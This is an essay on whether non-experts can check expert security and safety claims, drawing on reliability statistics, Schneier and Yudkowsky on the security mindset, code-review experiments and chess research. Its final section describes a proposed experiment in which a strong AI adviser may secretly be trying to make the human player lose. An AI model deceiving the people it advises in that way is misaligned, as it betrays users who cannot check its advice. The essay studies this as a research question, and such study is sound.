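# Can non-experts audit expert security and safety claims in complex systems?

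## What is being claimed, and the argument that outsiders cannot check it

Companies that build aircraft, medical devices, encryption software and large AI models tell the public that their products are safe to use or hard to attack. Regulators, insurers, customers and journalists have to decide whether to believe them, but most know much less about the product than its builders, who have a stake in the answer. Many industries therefore employ inspectors, certifiers and auditors, though several writers on computer security doubt that checking by less skilled people achieves much. Socrates raises a similar doubt in Plato's *Charmides*, where he argues that a person without medical knowledge cannot tell a real physician from a pretender.

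### Claims, reviews and reviewers

A security claim is a claim that a system resists people who try to make it fail. A safety claim is a claim that a system will not cause serious harm in use, whether or not anyone is trying to make it fail. For example, the maker of an insulin pump with a radio link may make the safety claim that the pump will not deliver an overdose to a patient who uses it normally, and the security claim that nobody within radio range can take control of it. The pump could run for years without hurting anyone, and the first person who studies its radio protocol could still take control of it.

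Safety and security claims can overlap. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for inspecting the leading AI developers, counts harm that a user causes on purpose as a safety matter. A developer that claims safety in that sense is also claiming that its safeguards hold against people trying to defeat them.

Outside review is any examination of a claim by people who do not work for the claimant. An audit is an outside review that checks stated claims against evidence or a standard, with access to non-public information. A journalist who buys the pump and experiments with it is doing an outside review, while an engineer who checks the maker's claims against its source code and test records is doing an audit. How much an audit can establish depends partly on what the company has claimed. Brundage and colleagues give the example of a developer that claims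 only to have thought about safety before release. An auditor could confirm this, but the public would learn almost nothing. Brundage and colleagues also describe an "expectations gap", in which the public believes that an audit rules out fraud while the auditors' actual task is narrower.

A non-expert is someone who could not have produced the claim under review. This could be a legislator with no technical training, a programmer who has never worked on security, or an accomplished cryptographer reading an airliner's flight-control code for the first time. The expertise gap, which is the difference between the claimant's and the reviewer's skill in the subject of the claim, is enormous for the legislator but may be fairly small for the cryptographer. An argument that the legislator cannot check a claim therefore may not apply to the cryptographer.

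SNAFUcatchers' *Winter storm STELLA* documents an intermediate case. SNAFUcatchers is a consortium of Etsy, IBM, the stock exchange IEX and Ohio State University, and in March 2017 its engineers met to dissect failures they had caught before these became outages. They used so much technical shorthand that most listeners would have been lost. The Ohio State researchers were not fluent in it either, but after a year of working alongside the teams they could follow the discussion and contribute. The workshop did not test whether they could find an unknown fault, which is harder than following an expert's account of a known one.

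A system is complex when its behaviour depends on interactions that no single person holds in mind. SNAFUcatchers begin the same report with a rule they call Woods' Theorem: as a system grows more complex, the accuracy of any one agent's model of it falls rapidly. The rule is an unproven generalisation from experience, but the cases fit it. At one company, engineers changed the instructions for building a single test server, believing that setting up one server could not affect the others. An automatic process that ran every ten minutes picked up the change and began installing a new version of the Apache web server on several hundred machines, where it failed to start. The site stayed up because the process did not work on a few machines, which kept running the old version.

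Everyone who reviews or builds a complex system is a non-expert about part of it. This weakens the outsider's position, since nobody can review the whole system. But an insider's claim about the whole system is also weaker, because it rests partly on trust in colleagues.

### What a clean record shows

An obvious way to check a claim that nothing will go wrong is to run the system many times and count the failures. Suppose a reviewer runs it n times without a failure, and each run independently has the same unknown chance p of failing. The chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the largest p that would still produce it 5% of the time, the reviewer solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. The reviewer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, which is 0.1% for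 3,000 runs.

Doctors call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) took it from a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and applied it to surgeons' reports of keyhole operations with no serious complications. In published series where no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel, the upper limit on that risk ranged from 4 to 120 in 1,000 operations. The higher figure corresponds to a series of only about 25 patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, regulators require the same calculation when a particular side effect never appears in a drug's trials.

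The rule is useful for claims of this size, but the claims that makers of critical systems have to support would take far too long to test this way. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system with a permitted failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. By the rule of three, a tester would need three billion missions without a failure, or more than three million years of running time. Butler and Finelli calculated the expected wait for even one failure as about 1.14 million years with a single copy on test and 114,155 years with ten. They thought cost would rarely allow more than ten copies.

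They also asked whether a tester could save time by fixing bugs along the way and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 with one bug removed to below 0.001 with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 bugs were removed, but finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. All of these figures apply to black-box testing, where the tester sees only inputs and outputs. Someone who can read the code or prove things about it has other ways to check it.

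In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), the reliability researchers Littlewood and Strigini revisited their paper on this problem from two decades earlier and found that requirements still often lay near or beyond what anyone could demonstrate. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) recalled that sales talk in the 1980s gave the chance of catastrophic failure in Airbus's computerised flight controls as one in a billion per flight, and that Littlewood asked how a requirement had become a "claimed fact". Nobody, expert or otherwise, could have established that figure by testing before the aircraft flew. This did not make the aircraft dangerous, and Strigini also points out that scheduled air travel has been remarkably safe.

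### When an opponent picks the input

The rule of three assumes that the inputs in the test resemble the inputs in use, and that assumption fails when an attacker chooses the input.

*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue by Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of a system that accepts one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is roughly 8,000 binary digits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. Suppose that 10¹⁰⁰ of them, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, make the system misbehave. A random input still has only a 10⁻²³⁰⁰ chance of being one of them. A tester who tries a billion random inputs per second should expect to wait about 10²²⁹¹ seconds to find the first, compared with the universe's age of around 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds.

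If the tester had started at the Big Bang, they would now have recorded about 4 × 10²⁶ trials with no failures, and the rule of three would put the failure rate below 10⁻²⁶. That bound would be correct, but it would not protect the system's owner against someone who has read the code. Such a person might notice, for example, that the program never checks whether an incoming message fits the memory set aside for it. A message that is too long then overwrites neighbouring memory and can make the computer run instructions the attacker chose. The attacker needs only one bad input and finds it by understanding the system rather than by sampling inputs.

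Yudkowsky emphasizes the selection of inputs more than the attacker's cleverness. If a system has no bad inputs, a brilliant attacker does no better than a dull one. A process without malice can raise the same difficulty if it steers a system towards unusual states, which is why MIRI's dialogue extends the point to advanced AI. Some safety claims therefore have the same problem even when they concern no human attacker.

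In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues that a successful attack shows a system is insecure, but no observation can show that it is secure, because an attack may still succeed later. Herley mentions having used a six-letter lowercase password at a large online retailer for fifteen years without incident. This does not prove the password secure, nor does it refute an adviser who calls it insecure, unless the adviser commits to a date by which someone will guess it. Mathematical proofs of security help only under assumptions about what attackers can do. Herley's main target is the advice of security experts. If an expert insists that a safeguard is necessary, no event could prove the expert wrong, so a reviewer's demand for more precautions is as hard to test as a builder's assurance that the system is secure. Recommendations therefore accumulate,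 and nobody has grounds for removing one.

*Guarantees in Security* (2024) offers a more constructive reading, modeled on Karl Popper's account of science and Imre Lakatos's account of mathematics, in which people make security claims and improve them as others look for and find counterexamples. On this view, a system that has survived many attempts to break it deserves some provisional trust. How much trust it deserves depends on who made those attempts and how skilled they were.

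### The argument in five steps

The case against review by non-experts runs as follows.

1. Judging a security claim takes adversarial reasoning, that is, working out how an opponent would make the system fail.
2. Nobody can learn that skill quickly.
3. Someone much less skilled than the expert cannot tell sound expert reasoning from unsound.
4. Nor can such a person pick out the sound expert by outward signs, such as credentials or confidence.
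5. So a non-expert's approval adds little to the expert's own word.

The argument draws on several writers. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier is the best-known source for step 1. In *Schneier's Law* (2011), he observes that anyone can create a cipher they cannot break themselves, and that people then mistake their failure to break it for evidence of its strength. Charles Babbage had noticed the same conviction among amateurs in 1864. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier recalls a client with no cryptographic training who insisted on designing an encryption method. Schneier's company broke it in a day, then broke the client's repaired version in two days.

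Step 1 holds in general only if nothing else, such as a proof, a checklist or a set of well-tested parts, can substitute for inventing attacks. Yudkowsky accepts some substitutes in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, the sequel to the first dialogue. There, the security professional concedes that a careful programmer building something very simple could do tolerably well by looking up standard defences and using software that professionals have already checked. Step 1 is strongest for new kinds of systems.

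Yudkowsky is also the clearest advocate of step 2. MIRI's dialogue describes adversarial reasoning as hard to teach and beyond many people, though easier than the security mindset, the deeper habit of removing the assumptions on which a system's security rests. Its evidence is that the Internet would be far more secure if a few maxims were enough. This is weak evidence because software can be insecure for other reasons, and *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* itself describes companies that ship products with holes because they are behind schedule. An anecdote from Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, gives evidence both for and against step 2. As a student, he devised a cipher that seemed secure against any intelligence agency, and years later found it in introductory textbooks as a codebreaking exercise. He was a bright amateur and had missed the weakness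 entirely, but beginners were expected to find it with a little instruction. For step 2 to hold, the part of the skill that a reviewer uses must be slow to learn, not only full mastery.

The argument depends most on step 3, which has the weakest direct evidence. Schneier cites the psychologists Kruger and Dunning, who tested people on humour, grammar and logic. The lowest scorers were on average at the 12th percentile but guessed that they were at the 62nd. This shows that they misjudged their own ability, but it doesn't establish whether they would misjudge a stronger person's reasoning if it were laid out in front of them and they had time to ask questions. Step 3 requires that judging an argument be nearly as hard as producing it, even when the expert has to answer a rival or supply evidence that others can check.

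Plato makes the claim in step 4, that the would-be judge of experts "will only know his fellow in art". Yudkowsky applies it to companies that try to hire security advisers without having the skill themselves. Schneier supports step 1 but may not support step 4, since Schneier recommends asking anyone who offers a secure system what they have broken. A list of broken systems is an outward sign of skill that a non-expert can ask for. Step 4 is true only if such signs are too easy to fake, or too hard for a non-expert to interpret, to separate good experts from bad.

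Step 5 follows if non-experts would approve an unsound claim about as readily as a sound one. It concerns only approval, because a working attack is evidence against a claim whatever the reviewer's qualifications. The argument is about security claims, and it applies to safety claims only where somebody or something is selecting for failure.

Brundage and colleagues accept much of this argument. They write that many of the details that matter at AI companies require expert interpretation, so they would have independent specialists do the checking. Replacing the non-expert answers the first three steps but not step 4, because somebody still has to choose the specialists.

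## Adversarial reasoning and how quickly it can be learned

Sending in specialists would be unnecessary if regulators' and customers' existing reviewers could learn adversarial reasoning in a short course. Step 2 of the argument is that they cannot. This claim is hard to test, partly because writers on security disagree about what the skill consists of, and partly because the relevant experiments have measured different things.

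### Noticing how things could fail

Schneier's *The Security Mindset* (2008) begins with a toy ant farm he once opened with a friend. The ants weren't in the box, but it had a card on which the buyer could write an address for the company to send them to. The friend was surprised that ants could be sent by post. Schneier was more interested that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address a customer wrote down. He had a similar reaction to SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. Schneier thought of painting it on someone else's valuables and then calling the police.

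Neither example requires technical knowledge. Schneier argues that engineers are used to thinking about how to make things work, while security professionals think about how to make them fail, which most people don't do naturally. He suspects that it is far easier to teach someone cryptography, safecracking or document forgery than to teach them this way of thinking. Yudkowsky and others have relied on that remark, but Schneier presents it as speculation and gives no data.

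The rest of the essay is more hopeful. Schneier describes an undergraduate course at the University of Washington in which Tadayoshi Kohno tried to teach the mindset by having students write security reviews of everyday things, such as traffic lights, smart pill boxes and safe deposit boxes. One student had collected her car from a dealership by giving only her last name, and she worked out how a thief could do the same. Schneier thought her analysis was debatable because it depended on the dealership's liability and insurance, but he considered those questions a matter of domain expertise and cared more that she had noticed the problem. An outside reviewer needs to be able to notice such problems and judge whether they matter. A reviewer who can only notice them will raise many objections that the company can easily dismiss.

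Several readers of the essay replied that good engineers think about failure all the time. Another reader, Pat Cahalan, answered that engineers mostly think about failures nobody intends, such as a flood changing the soil beneath a building. Cahalan added that it is often better in practice to listen to the engineer, because natural failures can be orders of magnitude more likely than malicious ones. Petréa Mitchell, also a reader, pointed out that for many programs, asking how a user could do damage by accident is nearly the same as asking how an attacker could do it on purpose. If so, a safety inspector or usability tester who turns to security already has some relevant experience.

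### The password file

In MIRI's dialogue, Yudkowsky divides Schneier's mindset into two parts. The easier part, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is imagining attacks, including strange and clever ones, and blocking each of them. He thinks plenty of programmers can do this. The harder part, for which he mostly reserves the term security mindset, is guarding against mistakes in one's own reasoning about why the system is safe.

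His main example is a computer that has to check passwords. The simplest design keeps a file of everyone's passwords and compares what the user types with the entry in the file. Anyone who can read the file can log in as any user. A programmer with ordinary paranoia foresees this and moves the file to a protected part of the disk. But the protection consists of more code, which is more likely to contain undiscovered bugs because it runs less often than the rest. There may also be a way to read data off the disk that bypasses the protection.

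The programmer might then encrypt the file. But the computer needs to decrypt the file to check a password, so it has to keep the key somewhere, and an attacker who can read the file may also be able to read the key. Amber, the philanthropist in the dialogue, suggests hiding the key in a separate place so that the attacker has to steal two things. Coral, the security professional, asks why she would stop there instead of using seven keys in seven places.

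Seven keys would be extremely secure if the attacker had to get hold of each one separately. Suppose, to put some illustrative numbers on it, that an attacker has a 10% chance of reading any particular key. If these chances were independent, the chance of reading all seven would be 0.1⁷, or one in ten million. However, the keys all sit on the same disk behind the same file system. Let c be the chance that the attacker finds a single flaw that exposes the whole disk, and let q be the chance of reading a given key when there is no such flaw. The chance of losing all of n keys is then

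c + (1 − c) × qⁿ.

If c is 5%, q has to be about 5.3% for the total risk to any one key to be 10%. A second key lowers the chance of losing everything from 10% to about 5.3%. The other five keys together lower it to 5.0%, and adding more can't lower it further. More keys could even raise the risk because, as Coral points out, the code that hides the fourth key might contain the bug that lets an attacker read the disk.

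Coral's solution is to have the computer store a one-way hash of each password instead of the password itself. A one-way hash is the output of a function that is easy to compute but that nobody knows how to reverse. When a user logs in, the computer hashes what they typed and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who copies the file gets only hashes, which the system will not accept as passwords, so the designer no longer needs to assume that nobody can read the file.

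Coral would protect the file anyway, in case somebody has secretly broken the hash function. She would also add a salt, a random string that the computer mixes into each password before hashing it. Without a salt, a thief could hash a list of common passwords once and compare the results with every account. The system still wouldn't be perfectly secure, because an attacker might, for instance, read the password from the computer's working memory just after the user has typed it.

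A designer can sometimes remove an assumption without thinking of the attack that would exploit it. MIRI's dialogue borrows an example from the blog Freedom to Tinker. Companies that didn't want replies to their automatic emails used to send the emails from addresses at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered the domain and received the replies and bounced messages, some of which contained bank statements or information about military bases in Iraq. A sufficiently clever programmer might have foreseen this, but one with the security mindset would not have needed to. They would have been uneasy about assuming that mail sent to an address outside the company's control would disappear, and would have looked for a design that didn't depend on it.

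Examining assumptions may be more useful to an outside reviewer than inventing attacks. A reviewer with little imagination can still ask a company which assumptions its security claim depends on and which of them it could do without. Judging whether the company's list is complete takes more expertise.

### Whether it is one skill

Amber makes an objection that Coral doesn't fully answer. She accepts that hashing is more elegant than hiding keys, but she would expect a professional to know better standard solutions than she does, and she sees no difference in kind between the two designs. Programmers have been hashing passwords for decades, so someone who does it today may have the security mindset or may just have read a textbook. Coral replies that she can describe the difference but that the description may not get through, just as a listener can nod along without understanding why a mathematician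 finds one line of proof more promising than another. Even if she is right, an outsider has no way to check whether there is a difference.

Ordinary paranoia and security mindset could also differ only in degree. Hiding the password file, encrypting it, hashing the passwords and salting the hashes can be read as increasingly good answers to the same worry, and a programmer who keeps asking what happens if the latest defence fails will arrive at each in turn. If people either had the mindset or lacked it, one might expect marks on a security course to fall into two clusters. A former student who objected to Yudkowsky's account on this ground recalled that the exam marks on one such course had a single peak. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one class and an exam may test memory more than mindset. The same critic thought that most insecure software comes from organisations that lack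 even ordinary paranoia, which seems plausible judging by what companies neglect. At one of the critic's former employers, an engineer had used an unsafe printing function on a public web page, and nobody had thought to search the code for other uses of it.

Yudkowsky's position is also less extreme than it can sound. His dialogue supports the view that many people learn the skill slowly, but it gives no reason to think that instruction is useless. Coral compares security to programming, which some children pick up at five from a page of examples and some adults struggle with at twenty-five. She adds that the five-year-old will get much better with practice and that she is not talking about untrainable genius.

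Other critics argue that there are several attitudes rather than one, each tied to a role in developing a system, and they would build courses around those. Someone who is very good at breaking into finished products, for example, may be mediocre at designing a product that is hard to break into.

Schoenmakers, Greene and colleagues (2023), in *The security mindset*, offer some support for dividing the mindset into parts. They interviewed 21 cybersecurity professionals who strongly identified as having it, and the interviewees described three connected activities: monitoring for anomalies, investigating whether a flaw lies behind an anomaly, and evaluating whether the flaw matters in its wider context. In the car dealership example, the student was monitoring when she noticed that a last name had been enough, and Schneier's questions about insurance belong to evaluating. According to Schoenmakers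 and colleagues, the three activities develop in different ways. Their interviewees also mentioned downsides that earlier writers had left out, including strain on their mental health, tension at work and damaged personal relationships. Since everyone in the study already believed they had the mindset, the interviews can't show that it makes people better at the job or that other professionals lack it.

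The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* treats adversarial thinking as the field's fundamental skill and criticizes the many people who use the term without defining it, or who define it only as thinking like a hacker. Teachers can't teach or assess the skill if they can't say what is distinctive about how hackers think. The book draws on the psychologist Robert Sternberg's theory, which divides intelligence into analytical, creative and practical parts. These discussions have not produced a standard test of the skill. Experimenters have mostly measured whether people find a particular flaw planted in a piece of code, which is a narrower skill.

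### Asking reviewers to look

Reviewers find many more security flaws when they are asked to look for them. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) recruited 150 people online, most of them working software engineers, to review 160 lines of code that let users register for a website. The code contained two planted flaws. If the database reported an error, the program copied the failed command into a log file, along with the user's details. The program also hashed passwords, as Coral advises, but it used MD5, an old function that runs so fast that attackers can test enormous numbers of guesses. Researchers have also learned to construct different messages with the same MD5 hash.

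Braz and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one of four sets of instructions. One group received no special instructions. A second group learned that the researchers were interested in security problems and read a definition of a software vulnerability. The other two groups received the same information and a checklist. One group's checklist was general and had 22 items, while the other's had only seven, all of which applied to the code they were given.

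| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the leaking log | Found the weak hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

Reviewers who were given the instruction found 54% of the flaws they could have found, about four and a half times the 12% found by reviewers without it. Braz and colleagues report that the instruction made reviewers eight times more likely to find a flaw, but that figure is a ratio of odds (hits divided by misses).

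The instruction took about a minute to read and didn't mention log files or MD5, so the reviewers who benefited must already have known enough to recognise the flaws. One participant who didn't receive it said they had been paying attention to the code's structure and readability. Emmett Shear, a programmer and company founder, had earlier described something similar in a comment on Schneier's essay, saying he could think about building things or about breaking them, but not on the same day.

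The effect also shows up when people write code. Braz and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which Alena Naiakshina's group asked 40 computer science students to program password storage. Half of them received instructions that did not mention security, and none of those students stored the passwords securely. Twelve of the students who were asked for a secure solution achieved some level of security.

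The failure of the checklists matters more for outside review, because a checklist is an obvious thing to give an inspector who lacks expertise. Both checklists had items that pointed to the planted flaws, but a reviewer asked about weak cryptography still has to know that MD5 is weak. One participant who missed that flaw had considered MD5 and judged it a good choice. With about 40 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. But it does rule out that a good checklist would bring most reviewers up to the level of the two security engineers who piloted the materials, each of whom found both flaws.

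The experiment has other limits. Of the 522 people who opened it, only 165 finished, and those who did may have been unusually conscientious. Braz and colleagues also scored reviewers only on the two planted flaws, so a reviewer who objected to every line would have scored very well. In a different experiment, thirty hired developers reviewed a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and those who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones. An instruction to look for security problems may work partly by making people quicker to complain, which would be less helpful to a regulator who has to decide which complaints to pursue.

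These results also cannot be generalized to people with no technical training, because nearly all of the participants could read code and most did so every day. Asking a legislator to focus on security would not help them see anything wrong with MD5.

### Learning known attacks

A year earlier, in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues had reported an experiment showing how much it matters whether someone has seen an attack before. They asked 146 people, 105 of whom had at least three years of professional experience, to review a program for managing employees' holidays. Each participant saw one of two versions, chosen at random.

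In the first version, the program built a database query by pasting in whatever employee number it received. An attacker can type a quotation mark followed by a condition that is always true, such as '1' = '1', and the query will match every employee. This is SQL injection, which appears in textbooks and even in jokes. In the second version, the program priced extra holiday by multiplying a daily rate by the number of days the employee wanted to buy, but never checked that the number was positive. An employee who entered minus ten days would receive money.

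Both flaws arise because the program doesn't check its input, and a programmer can fix both by adding that check. But 52 of the 80 reviewers who saw the first version (65%) found the injection flaw, while only 14 of the 66 who saw the second (21%) found the negative-number flaw. Most of those who found the injection flaw said that it was a common problem or that they had dealt with it before.

Braz and colleagues then told all the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and invited those who had missed it to look again. Of the 28 people who had missed the injection, 13 now found it, compared with only 7 of the 52 who had missed the negative number. Even with this hint, 60 people never found the flaw in their version, although the code was fewer than 150 lines long. Eight of those who missed the negative number had mistaken a different bug for the vulnerability.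 The researchers had planted that bug to check that people were paying attention.

The comparison between the two versions is randomised, but it uses only one flaw of each type, and the negative number may have been harder to see for reasons unrelated to textbooks. The second look is weaker evidence because no group looked again without a warning. Some of the 20 late discoveries may be due to the extra time, or to the questions about security that everyone answered in between.

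Neither experiment included any teaching, so they show the value of knowing an attack but not how long it takes to learn one. *Understanding the how and the why*, by Fulton, Votipka and colleagues, gives a better idea of that. It followed 14 teams of undergraduates through a three-week class built around a contest called Build It, Break It, Fix It. Each team spent a week programming a smart-home controller with rules about who may operate which device. The teams then received one another's code and earned points by attacking it, but lost points for each day they left a known hole in their own.

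The researchers counted 80 different vulnerabilities in the teams' code at the end of the building week, and the students found 61 of them. They discovered nearly all of the simple programming mistakes by accident, while testing for something else. They were less successful with flaws that came from a misunderstanding of the security requirements, and the ones they missed took deeper knowledge to exploit. Although the rules gave extra points for novel discoveries, teams generally went after obvious problems rather than more complex ones.

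The students still showed signs of learning. When another team exploited a misunderstanding in their code, they usually understood the explanation and fixed the fault, and some then wrote similar attacks against other teams. These students had learned a type of attack from an example within days and applied it to code they hadn't written, which is a good part of what a reviewer of an ordinary system has to do.

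Fulton and colleagues also found that teams that wrote detailed designs before programming left out fewer protections and made fewer slips. But if the design contained a misunderstanding, these teams tended to stick with it, even after others had found vulnerabilities. They had taken precautions against the threats they could think of but had not questioned the reasoning behind those precautions. In terms of Yudkowsky's distinction, they had acquired some ordinary paranoia in three weeks but not much security mindset. Another possible explanation is that they were reluctant to revise a design they had worked hard on, because of pride or the time it would take.

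The course is a limited measure of teaching because it had no comparison class and did not test the same students before and after. Fourteen teams searched the code between them, so the 61 discoveries are weak evidence of the detection rate of one reviewer working alone. People who can already program seem able to learn to use common attacks within weeks. Learning a wide repertoire of them probably takes months, but nobody has measured this well.

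Experience on the job does not reliably teach what a course leaves out. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (Paul, Turzo and Bosu, 2021) compared 516 code reviews that caught a security defect with 374 that missed one. The reviews came from Chromium OS, the open-source project behind Google's Chromebook laptops, where colleagues have to approve every change. Reviewers tended to catch flaws visible in a few lines, such as a call to an unsafe function or a miscalculated buffer size. They tended to miss flaws that required understanding a larger part of the program, such as how it manages logins, or that appear only when the program runs. They were also more likely to miss a flaw when a change touched many directories.

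Paul and colleagues found, to their surprise, that developers who had done more reviews were more likely to miss a vulnerability. Practice may not be the cause, since a project may well send its most difficult changes to its most experienced reviewers, or give them so many that they hurry. The records also can't be used to estimate how often reviewers miss flaws in general, because the researchers collected the two groups of reviews in different ways and nobody can count undiscovered flaws. Similarly, in the experiment with seven known vulnerabilities, more experienced developers were not necessarily more accurate or effective. In the experiment with the holiday program, Braz and colleagues found no significant effect of years in the profession, although people did better if they often reviewed code or routinely considered vulnerabilities when writing it. The length of a reviewer's career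 is therefore a poor guide to whether they can find flaws.

### Finding new kinds of failure

All of the flaws in these experiments were of types that specialists had already catalogued. A security claim about a new kind of system may fail in a way nobody has described, and Yudkowsky thinks the security mindset is indispensable there. There is much less evidence on how people learn to handle such cases.

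Jensen, Berland and Chatterjee (2025), in *Do CS Undergraduates Show Evidence of a Security Mindset without Formal Coursework?*, came closest to setting an open-ended problem. They asked 15 students to think aloud while working for an hour each on a simple adventure game. Players could stop and later resume by typing in a passcode that recorded their progress. The students had to write the passcode system and knew that players would try to cheat, but the researchers did not tell them how. The task had no standard solution to look up. Only two of the students had taken a cryptography course.

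Thirteen of the fifteen students showed some awareness of threats. One noticed that the existing passcode was the name of a level, and skipped to a late level by typing its name. Seven discovered that players could restore their health by any amount, even beyond the permitted maximum. This flaw resembles the one that most professional reviewers had missed, which allowed a negative number of holidays. Unlike those professionals, the students knew about the cheats and could play the game as well as read its code, so the comparison is better evidence about the effect of review conditions than about talent.

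Their defences were often poor. Three students disguised the passcode with a shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet and is easy enough for a beginner to break. One of them guessed that it was probably useless by cryptographic standards. Another student assumed that nobody would be crazy enough to start a million games. Jensen and colleagues did not grade the security of the code, because they were studying how students think about threats. They also set a low bar for awareness of threats, which a student could meet just by recognising that the task was about security. The study shows that beginners have something for a teacher to build on, but it included no training or comparison group, so it can't show how far they would get.

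Some people say they learned the security mindset from examples. One programmer traced it to an internship of about twelve weeks at an organisation that had to worry about hostile governments. The instructors would present an encryption method with a convincing argument that it was hard to break, then break it in front of the interns by getting around the argument, for instance by measuring the physical device that ran it. The interns then had to break things themselves, alongside others doing the same. The programmer later forgot being taught, and for years thought that the mindset was easy and that people without it were lazy. Another writer had once lacked the mindset entirely, and credited years of exposure to Yudkowsky's examples with the ability to spot fatal problems that others overlooked.

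These accounts are evidence against the skill being purely innate, and the internship suggests that it can be learned in months. But they come from people judging their own ability, which Schneier's amateur cipher designers get wrong. The former intern also suspected that the organisation had selected people who were likely to pick up the skill, and that the training had merely brought out an ability they already had.

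University courses meant to teach the security mindset have not produced better data. In Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset*, an assignment based on Schneier's examples, students earn three points for posting one observation before the midterm break and three for posting another after it. This is a sensible way to build a habit, but it doesn't measure whether students get better at finding flaws.

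It is hard to test whether training helps people find new kinds of failure, partly because experimenters can only plant flaws they already understand. Researchers would need systems whose weaknesses were discovered only after the review. They would also need many trained and untrained reviewers, because successes would be too rare to compare in small groups. Without such a test, nobody knows whether this skill takes months or years to learn, or whether most people can learn it.

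Step 2 is therefore wrong about one kind of review and unproven about another. If a company claims that its product withstands the usual attacks, a programmer from outside the security profession could become a useful reviewer fairly quickly, though not a reliable one. If it claims that its product will withstand attacks that haven't been invented yet, there is no good evidence that a short course would help. In the experiments on both kinds of review, the reviewers searched for flaws on their own and could not question an expert who had already searched, which is the situation in step 3.

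## What chess shows about judging a stronger player's advice

To test step 3, an experimenter needs to know how much more skilled the adviser is than the person taking the advice, and whether the advice was good. Both are often matters of opinion in security, but chess players have numerical ratings based on their results, and an engine (a program that plays far better than any human) can check the advice after the game.

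### Measuring the gap

An Elo rating is a number for playing strength, set so that the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. A win counts as one point and a draw as half a point. If a player's rating is d points below the opponent's, the player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

When two players have equal ratings, d is 0 and E is 0.5. When d is 200, 10^(d/400) is about 3.16, so E is 1/4.16, or about 0.24. When d is 400, E is 1/11, or about 0.09, and when d is 800, it is 1/101, or about 0.01. Each extra 400 points of rating difference multiplies the ratio of the stronger player's expected score to the weaker player's by ten.

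*The Role of Domain-Specific Practice, Handedness and Starting Age in Chess* (Gobet and Campitelli, 2007) puts grandmasters' ratings above about 2,500 and those of "class A" players, who are strong amateurs, between 1,800 and 2,000. A class A player rated 1,900 could expect to score about one point in a hundred games against a grandmaster rated 2,700.

The formula applies to players who have to find their own moves. Someone taking advice only has to choose between moves others have found, but according to Step 3, that isn't much easier, at least when the gap in skill is large.

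### What a strong player has learned

*Perception in Chess* (Chase and Simon, 1973) studied what strong players see on the board that weak players miss. Three players, ranging from a master to a novice, copied one position in plain view and set up another from memory after looking at it for five seconds. Chase and Simon used the players' glances and pauses to infer which pieces they treated as a group.

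In memory tests of this kind, players just below master level put back about 72% of the pieces, good amateurs about half and novices about a third. But when the experimenters placed the pieces at random, everyone from master to novice remembered only three or four. This suggests that masters have learned many arrangements that occur in real games and recognise them at a glance, rather than simply having better memories. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Templates in Chess Memory*, later showed players up to five positions in a row. The experts remembered more pieces than the original theory predicted, so they may store larger patterns than Chase and Simon had supposed.

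On this theory, a familiar pattern also brings plausible moves to mind, so a master can spend the available time calculating those. A weaker player has less guidance about what to examine, which matters when taking advice. An adviser who explains a move will usually say how the opponent is likely to reply, and the weaker player can follow each step without noticing that the adviser has left out the strongest reply.

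It takes a long time to learn these patterns. Gobet and Campitelli cite an estimate by Simon and Chase that a class A player has spent 1,000 to 5,000 hours on chess and a master 10,000 to 50,000. Their own survey of 104 Argentinian players found that the slowest to reach master level needed eight times as much practice as the fastest. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Deliberate Practice*, a summary of their work, every master had practised for at least 3,000 hours. The players reported these hours themselves, often years later, so the figures are rough. Still, 3,000 hours is about a year and a half of full-time work, and a reviewer with a deadline cannot spend that long catching up with the expert.

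### Advisers who might be lying

In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020), Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues proposed an experiment in which a strong chess program advises a weaker player who doesn't know whether it is trying to help them or make them lose. They wanted to learn how people might use an AI system much more capable than themselves, but anyone who relies on an expert with unknown motives has a similar problem.

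Sometimes it makes sense to follow advice that one can't evaluate. Miller and colleagues imagine a prize behind one of N doors and an adviser who knows which. A player who guesses has a 1/N chance of finding the prize, so following the adviser is better if the chance that the adviser is honest is above 1/N. With ten doors, following an adviser who has only a 20% chance of being honest is better than guessing. A chess player in a hopeless position also has little to lose by listening. But in a reasonable position, blind trust could turn a likely draw into a loss, so the player needs some way to judge the suggested moves.

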